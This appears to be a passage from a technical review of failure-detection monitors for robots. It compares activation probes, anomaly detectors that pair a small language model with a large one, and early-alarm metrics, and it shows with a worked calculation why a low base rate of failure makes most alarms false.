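The probe's lead on the real arm is small. The simple average of the six published task results is 72% for the probe and 70% for Robometer, so the overall figures must weight the tasks unequally. Each task had only 20 runs. The probe scored 26% on the coffee beans, worse than guessing, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to spills that happen by chance and fill a small part of the image. But its score on the beans rose to 84% when they trained it only on other tasks, so the low score may be due more to the small sample than to pouring.

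The last two rows, both from Sinha and colleagues, suggest using a small model to notice unusual things and a much larger one to judge whether they matter. A model with 110 million parameters was about as good as GPT-4 at noticing that something was unusual, because it could compare the scene with stored experience. A 7-billion-parameter model used in the same way reached 95%, but took 320 milliseconds on the Jetson instead of 28. Both models received perfect descriptions of the objects. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did little better than chance at judging whether the unusual thing mattered. GPT-4 improved from 79% to 90% on that task when it reasoned in writing, which is the slow part.

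Most of these measures give full credit for detecting a failure even if the alarm comes too late to prevent it. Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms raised at or before the failure. Their detector scored 48 on familiar real-robot tasks and 26 on new ones, where the best rival scored 25. On this scale, a perfect detector would score 100, and raising alarms at the start of randomly chosen runs would score 20. Fast computation does not help if the robot model's activations contain no early sign of failure.

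Their method also sets limits on false alarms and on missed early warnings together, and refuses to give a threshold if the data cannot support both. It refused in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. Where it did give one, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases. The two limits also show how far to trust an alarm. If the robot fails in a share π of runs, the monitor catches at least a share β of failures and wrongly stops at most a share α of successes, then the chance that an alarm is right is at least

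πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

If a monitor detects β = 60% of failing runs and raises false alarms in α = 20% of successful ones, 67% of its alarms are correct for a robot that fails in 40% of its runs, as research robots often do. For a robot that fails in 2% of runs, only 6% are correct. A monitor that works well in the laboratory could therefore interrupt a reliable robot mostly when nothing is wrong, and if each alarm calls a large model, most of those calls would be unnecessary too.
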